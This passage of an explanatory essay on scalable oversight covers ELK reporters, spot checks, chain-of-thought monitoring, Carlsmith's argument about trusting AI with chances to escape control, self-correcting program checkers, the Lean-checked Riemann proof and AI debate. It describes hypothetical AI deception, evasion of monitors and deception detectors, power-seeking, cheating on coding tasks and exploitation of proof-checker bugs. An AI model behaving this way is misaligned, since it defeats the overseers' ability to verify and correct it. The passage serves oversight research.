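The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later held a competition for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The center's *ELK prize results* points out that a human simulator could make its answers hard to predict by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video. Varma and Kumar co-wrote a prize-winning proposal in which the system has to base its predictions on the reporter's answers. A human simulator would leave out whatever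 people miss, which would make the predictions worse. The proposal works only if the training includes situations that require better-than-human understanding.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe a way it might fail. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. The experiments on graders gave mixed evidence on this question.

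### Expensive checks on hard cases

One case that the usual checker gets wrong can distinguish the two rules, if somebody can find the true answer by other means. If a system that follows the checker's rule is wrong on 1% of hard cases, checking a random sample of 300 this way will very probably reveal an error. If each case takes an expert a week, the sample will take almost six years of work, which is expensive but possible. Developers could also use the results for training. If they choose the cases only after the system has finished the work, nothing in the task can reveal which ones they will check.

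Christiano and colleagues discuss a version in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong.

But a reporter could imitate a person thorough enough to consider all 100. It would pass this test and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, or help them break a hard judgement into easier ones, but the predictor might still rely on something people hadn't learned.

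Resource-intensive checks are therefore very effective when someone can settle any case given enough resources. If nobody can settle the hardest cases, these checks produce a better checker, and the original argument then applies to that checker.

### Evidence from inside the system

Step 4 of the argument assumes that people look only at outputs. The two reporters work differently inside, so a researcher who could see how each one produces its answer might tell them apart on an easy case.

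The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the easiest internal evidence to read. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If this trend continues, OpenAI expects to become much less confident in its current monitoring systems.

Researchers can also study a network's internal calculations. For the vault, they would look for an internal state that means "the diamond is here". If they only observed the state, they could confirm its meaning only on cases where they already knew the answer, and a state that means "people would think the diamond is here" would pass the same test. But they can also change the state. If the predictor then forecasts different physical events in the vault, the state is probably about the diamond and not about people's beliefs.

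### Generalisation without room for mistakes

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what people would need to know before giving an AI system a real opportunity to escape human control. Nobody can safely test whether the system would take the opportunity, and if it did, people might not be able to try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

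People do sometimes trust behaviour they have never tested. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. For AI systems, Carlsmith proposes four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on inputs that are safe to test, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't behaving well there in order to mislead people about what it would do elsewhere.
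3. Rule out other reasons why it might stop following instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that forbid the dangerous behaviour.

Carlsmith expects the first three steps to be very hard and the fourth to be easier. Some errors are acceptable in the first, because a system that has learned to cheat on coding tasks won't necessarily try to seize power. Far fewer are acceptable in the second, which Carlsmith considers the hardest. One possible test is to give the system a fake opportunity to seize power, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise it as fake. Training the system with a deception detector is also risky, because the system may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

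Researchers might approach the third step as in this example. Suppose a system can always press a button that gives it more computing power, and its developers train it not to. The training includes no fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether the system will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan, the developers can also leave fans of three other teams out of the training and test the system on them. If it never presses the button in these tests, it very likely won't press it with Dolphins fans either, unless it is deliberately misleading the developers.

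This works because one group of fans is much like another, but a system's first real opportunity to take power may differ from everything developers can safely rehearse. Carlsmith recommends that developers at least avoid increasing the system's abilities when that opportunity first arises, since new abilities could change its behaviour in less predictable ways.

The requirement to behave safely also covers only the dangerous inputs the system will actually meet, and developers who succeed with one generation of systems can use it to help with the next. Carlsmith still thinks some uncertainty may be impossible to remove, and points out that people would face much the same problem in choosing a human to trust with the power to take over the world.

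## Can the check of a large case be broken into small checks?

The check of a large case can be broken into small checks if a known rule connects the large answer to smaller ones, and if any error in the large answer means that at least one of the smaller answers is also wrong. Formal proofs and some calculations meet these conditions. Research judgements often don't, which is the main difficulty in using this approach to oversee AI.

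### Checking a program without trusting it

No program can decide, for every other program, whether it does its job correctly. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan therefore aimed for something more modest: checking the one answer that a user needs. Their checker is a fast program that can run the untrusted program P on inputs of its own choice. For every input x, it has to meet two conditions:

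- If P is right on all inputs, the checker accepts P's answer on x with probability at least 2/3.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability less than 1/3.

Repeating the check and taking a majority vote brings these probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as the user likes. No condition applies when P is right on x but wrong on some other input.

For example, suppose P reports that two computer networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the machines turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, randomly shuffles its labels, and asks P whether the result has the same structure as the first network. If the structures differ, a correct P answers yes exactly when the coin picked the first network. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives P no information about the toss, so P has only a half chance of answering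 correctly. If the checker repeats this 20 times with new tosses and shuffles, P's chance of passing every round is then less than one in a million.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea from single answers to whole programs. Rubinfeld and Sudan, who developed similar tests for polynomials, describe the aim of this research as using an untrusted program to compute a function.

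Suppose a program P should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. It is wrong on two of the 101 possible inputs, and 50 is one of them. A user can still find the answer for 50 by picking a random number r from 0 to 100 and subtracting P(r) from P(50 + r). If r is 73, then 50 + r is 123, which leaves a remainder of 22. P(22) is 53 and P(73) is 6, and the difference, 47, is the right answer for 50. Each of the two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the chance that P is wrong on at least one of them is at most 4/101. A majority vote over several values of r makes an error very unlikely.

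The user also needs to know that P is right on most inputs. One test is to pick random x and y and check whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y), again using remainders. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that nearly always passes agrees with multiplication by some fixed number on nearly all inputs. That number might be 8 instead of 7, so the user should also test whether P(r + 1) equals P(r) + 7 for random r. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) states that the user can choose the acceptable chance of error in advance, and that both the test and the correction are efficient.

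### The permanent

The permanent is a much harder function that people can test and correct in a similar way. To calculate it from a square matrix (a table of numbers), you take every way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the entries in each choice, and add up the products. A 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 when they can't, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

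A 30-by-30 matrix has 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², such products. There are shortcuts, but the running time of every known exact method still grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

A permanent can be expanded along its first row into smaller ones. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1, 3), (1, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 1). For each entry in the first row, delete its row and column and find the permanent of what remains:

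2 × (4×1 + 2×2) + 1 × (1×1 + 2×3) + 3 × (1×2 + 4×3) = 16 + 7 + 42 = 65.

Someone who trusts a program on 2-by-2 matrices can therefore test it on 3-by-3 ones, and so on for larger sizes. But the program might be right on most smaller matrices and wrong on the ones used in the expansion.

Richard Lipton found a way around this in 1989. *Lecture 16* (Sudan and Christiano, 2009) explains his method, which turns one matrix, on which the program may be wrong, into several random ones.

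Let M be the matrix with rows (3, 5) and (2, 4), and use remainders after division by 101. Choose a random matrix R, such as the one with rows (60, 17) and (8, 95), and ask the program for the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R:

| t | Rows of M + tR | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (63, 22) and (10, 99) | 94 |
| 2 | (22, 39) and (18, 93) | 21 |
| 3 | (82, 56) and (26, 87) | 5 |

The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree 2, so these three values determine it. Its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of M, is always three times the first value minus three times the second plus the third. Here that is 3 × 94 − 3 × 21 + 5 = 224, which leaves a remainder of 22. Direct calculation gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22 as well. (For large permanents, the user needs a larger prime than 101.)

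Each of the three matrices, taken alone, is equally likely to be any 2-by-2 matrix. The program can be wrong on M every time without affecting the result. For an n-by-n matrix, the polynomial has degree n, so the method needs n + 1 random matrices. If the program is wrong on one in 1,000 30-by-30 matrices, the chance that any of the 31 answers is wrong is at most 3.1%. Taking a majority vote over several choices of R makes an incorrect final result even less likely.

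Expansion and interpolation together give a test that climbs from small matrices to large ones. Once the program has proved right on most matrices of size k, the tester does the following:

1. Pick a random matrix of size k + 1 and ask the program for its permanent.
2. Expand the matrix into k + 1 matrices of size k.
3. Find the permanent of each by Lipton's method, so that a few wrong answers at size k do no harm.
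4. Combine these results and compare the total with the program's answer.

If the program passes for enough random matrices, the tester moves on to the next size. One test at size 30 takes 30 × 30 = 900 runs of the program on matrices of size 29, multiplied by the number of votes. That is a lot of work for one matrix, but far less than computing 10³² products.

Errors don't build up over the 29 steps as they did in the 1,000-step task, because the tester corrects them at each size. Majority voting works here because the tester chooses each R independently, so errors in different votes are independent however bad the program is. Most other settings lack this independence.

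### Answers that depend on earlier questions

This reasoning assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same question. Sudan and Christiano point out that a prover (anyone or anything that tries to convince the tester) can instead adapt its answers to the tester's earlier questions. Such a prover might fool a tester that no fixed program could fool.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol that works even then. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the permanent of M above is 23. Expanding M gives 3 × 4 + 5 × 2, so the claim depends on two 1-by-1 permanents, which are the numbers 4 and 2. The tester finds the line 6 − 2t, which equals 4 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. The prover must give a formula h(t) for the permanents along this line. To defend 23, it needs 3h(1) + 5h(2) = 23, so it might offer h(t) = 3t − 2, which gives h(1) = 1 and h(2)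 = 4. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and of the 101 possible values of t, these two agree only at 42. A tester who compares them at a random t therefore catches the lie with probability 100/101.

With a larger matrix, the comparison at t is a claim about the permanent of one smaller matrix, which the tester checks in the same way. Each round therefore replaces many smaller claims with a single one. When the smaller matrices have size k, the formula has degree at most k², so a false formula matches the true one at no more than k² values of t. (The lecture notes use k + 1, which seems to be a slip but doesn't affect the conclusion.) For a 30-by-30 matrix and a prime just above a billion, the chance that a liar escapes detection across all rounds is at most 8,555 in a billion.

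Adi Shamir soon extended this to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

### Problems without this structure

Lipton's method needs random instances that are as informative as the one the user cares about. Many problems seem to have none, including satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. A satisfiability instance does break into two smaller ones, one with a chosen variable set to true and one with it set to false, and it has a solution if either of them does. But random instances can be useless as tests. With 100 variables and 1,000 random conditions that each involve three of them, fewer than one instance in 10²⁷ has a solution, so a program that always answers "no solution"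 would pass any realistic number of such tests.

Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed that if satisfiability had a random self-reduction of the usual kind, a large hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most experts consider unlikely. Ordinary software is usually even less like the permanent. For example, nobody can work out a company's correct payroll by combining the payrolls of a few random companies.

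### Seventeen million lines of small steps

A certificate can make up for a lack of algebraic structure by providing extra information that lets someone check an answer without trusting its source. The prime factors of RSA-896 are a short certificate. A formal proof is a certificate that is often very long, but it divides an argument into steps small enough for a program, called a kernel, to check each one against a fixed list of rules. One rule is that B follows from A and "if A then B". If every step fits the rules, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however many steps there are.

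The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is an extreme example. Alpöge found it with Claude, and it fills 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. There was no ordinary paper to read instead, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

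Programs checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes on 64. A third, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five of the files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume what it should prove.

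Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it.

Using several checkers helps only if they don't share a fault. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Checkers written separately by different programmers are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but they all implement Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all.

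Breitner therefore wrote con-leche. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that neither checker can accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

### Is it the right theorem?

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

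People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a version that covered only exponents divisible by 4, Fermat's argument for the fourth power would prove it, and every kernel would accept the proof.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The hypothesis excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is also zero.

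The reason for excluding 1 is less obvious. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and the formal definition gives an arbitrary value of about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that Loeffler's first version did not exclude 1, and that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that first version would have been false. Because the value is not 0, the two versions are equivalent.

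Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly, so people had to judge only a few lines and the definitions behind them, instead of 17 million lines. These definitions are in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts check carefully.

Other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote outside Mathlib. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

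People also have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Xena counts about 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

### Decomposition and debate

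Most work that people want from AI has no formal language in which a program could check each step. In 2018, researchers proposed several ways to have people check the steps instead. In iterated amplification, by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, a person splits a question into easier ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help with harder questions in the next round.

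*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one model, the defender, claims that a million-line payroll program has no serious fault. The defender splits this into ten claims about parts of the program, and the other model, the critic, picks one to dispute. The defender then splits that claim into ten. After six rounds, the dispute is about a single line, which the judge can read. Some of the claims also have to cover how the parts fit together, since parts that are each correct can still fail when combined.

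Irving and colleagues compared this with problems in complexity theory. A judge who can follow only short arguments can settle problems such as factoring when a single adviser provides a certificate. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing a debate between two perfect debaters.

In a board game, deciding whether the first player can force a win may require searching more positions than any computer could. But if two perfect players play one game, a judge can find the answer just by seeing whether the first player wins.

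The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge is right about the final step, and that a false claim always contains a false part that the opposing debater can find. The judge depends on that debater to expose a lie, because the judge doesn't have the random numbers and algebra that let someone checking a permanent catch a lone liar.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this in 2020, known as obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater can quickly find out with a standard test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But working out which one could require finding a factor, and no published method can do that for some numbers of this size. The honest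 debater has to guess, and loses if the guess is wrong. In this example the honest debater could present the test instead, but for a misleading research argument there may be no such test.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules. One debater splits the claim, and the other gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in these probabilities. If the dishonest debater split the possible factors into a million ranges, the argument would probably fail this condition, because each range would almost certainly contain no factor whether or not the number was prime.

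### What debate experiments have found

In the original paper's experiment, a model had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could check part of each argument. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate the same year on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics. There, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate therefore seems to help more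 reliably when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks ability.

Two studies from 2025 are closer to the situations that worry people who oversee AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people, including some who were initially sceptical of the mainstream view, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They judged the claims 4% to 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue than after talking to one.

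*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* measured how well oversight works against a stronger opponent in four games, including debate. Engels and colleagues estimated that when the overseen model is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeds 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would score about 91%. The estimated success rates fell further for larger gaps.

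### Disputed and correlated judgements

Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which raises two objections to using such methods for safety research. One is that some small questions will still require judgements that people dispute, such as how much one experiment matters for deciding whether a new model is scheming. Existing methods assume that a single person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. If the judge misjudges how much the experiment matters, any safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong too.

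The other objection is that the results of the small checks are not simple to combine. Debate usually splits a claim into the parts of a deductive argument, whose conclusion is true if all the parts are. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and how strongly they support the conclusion together depends on whether their errors are related, as in the example of ten papers that share an assumption.

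Checking every pair of papers for a connection isn't enough either. Suppose three papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors in any two of them are independent. If the errors in all three were independent together, the chance that all three papers are wrong would be 0.1%. But that chance can be anywhere from 0 to 1%, because errors can be related across three papers without being related in any pair.

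Using more AI judges may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful if each small question is easier to judge correctly than the original one. They regard it as an open question how often this is true in safety research.

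Three of the same researchers, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Irving, had set out a more optimistic plan with Benjamin Hilton in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They would train a research agent through debate, keep training it while it is in use, and use it only where some errors are tolerable, so the judge could sometimes be wrong. The plan suits routine research tasks better than the final decision about whether a new model is safe, where a single mistake could be disastrous.

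To make recombination easier, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check closely. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would score higher if its predictions were more accurate. People would then have far fewer related judgements to combine. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, studies that led the second agent to the same mistaken conclusions would score well.
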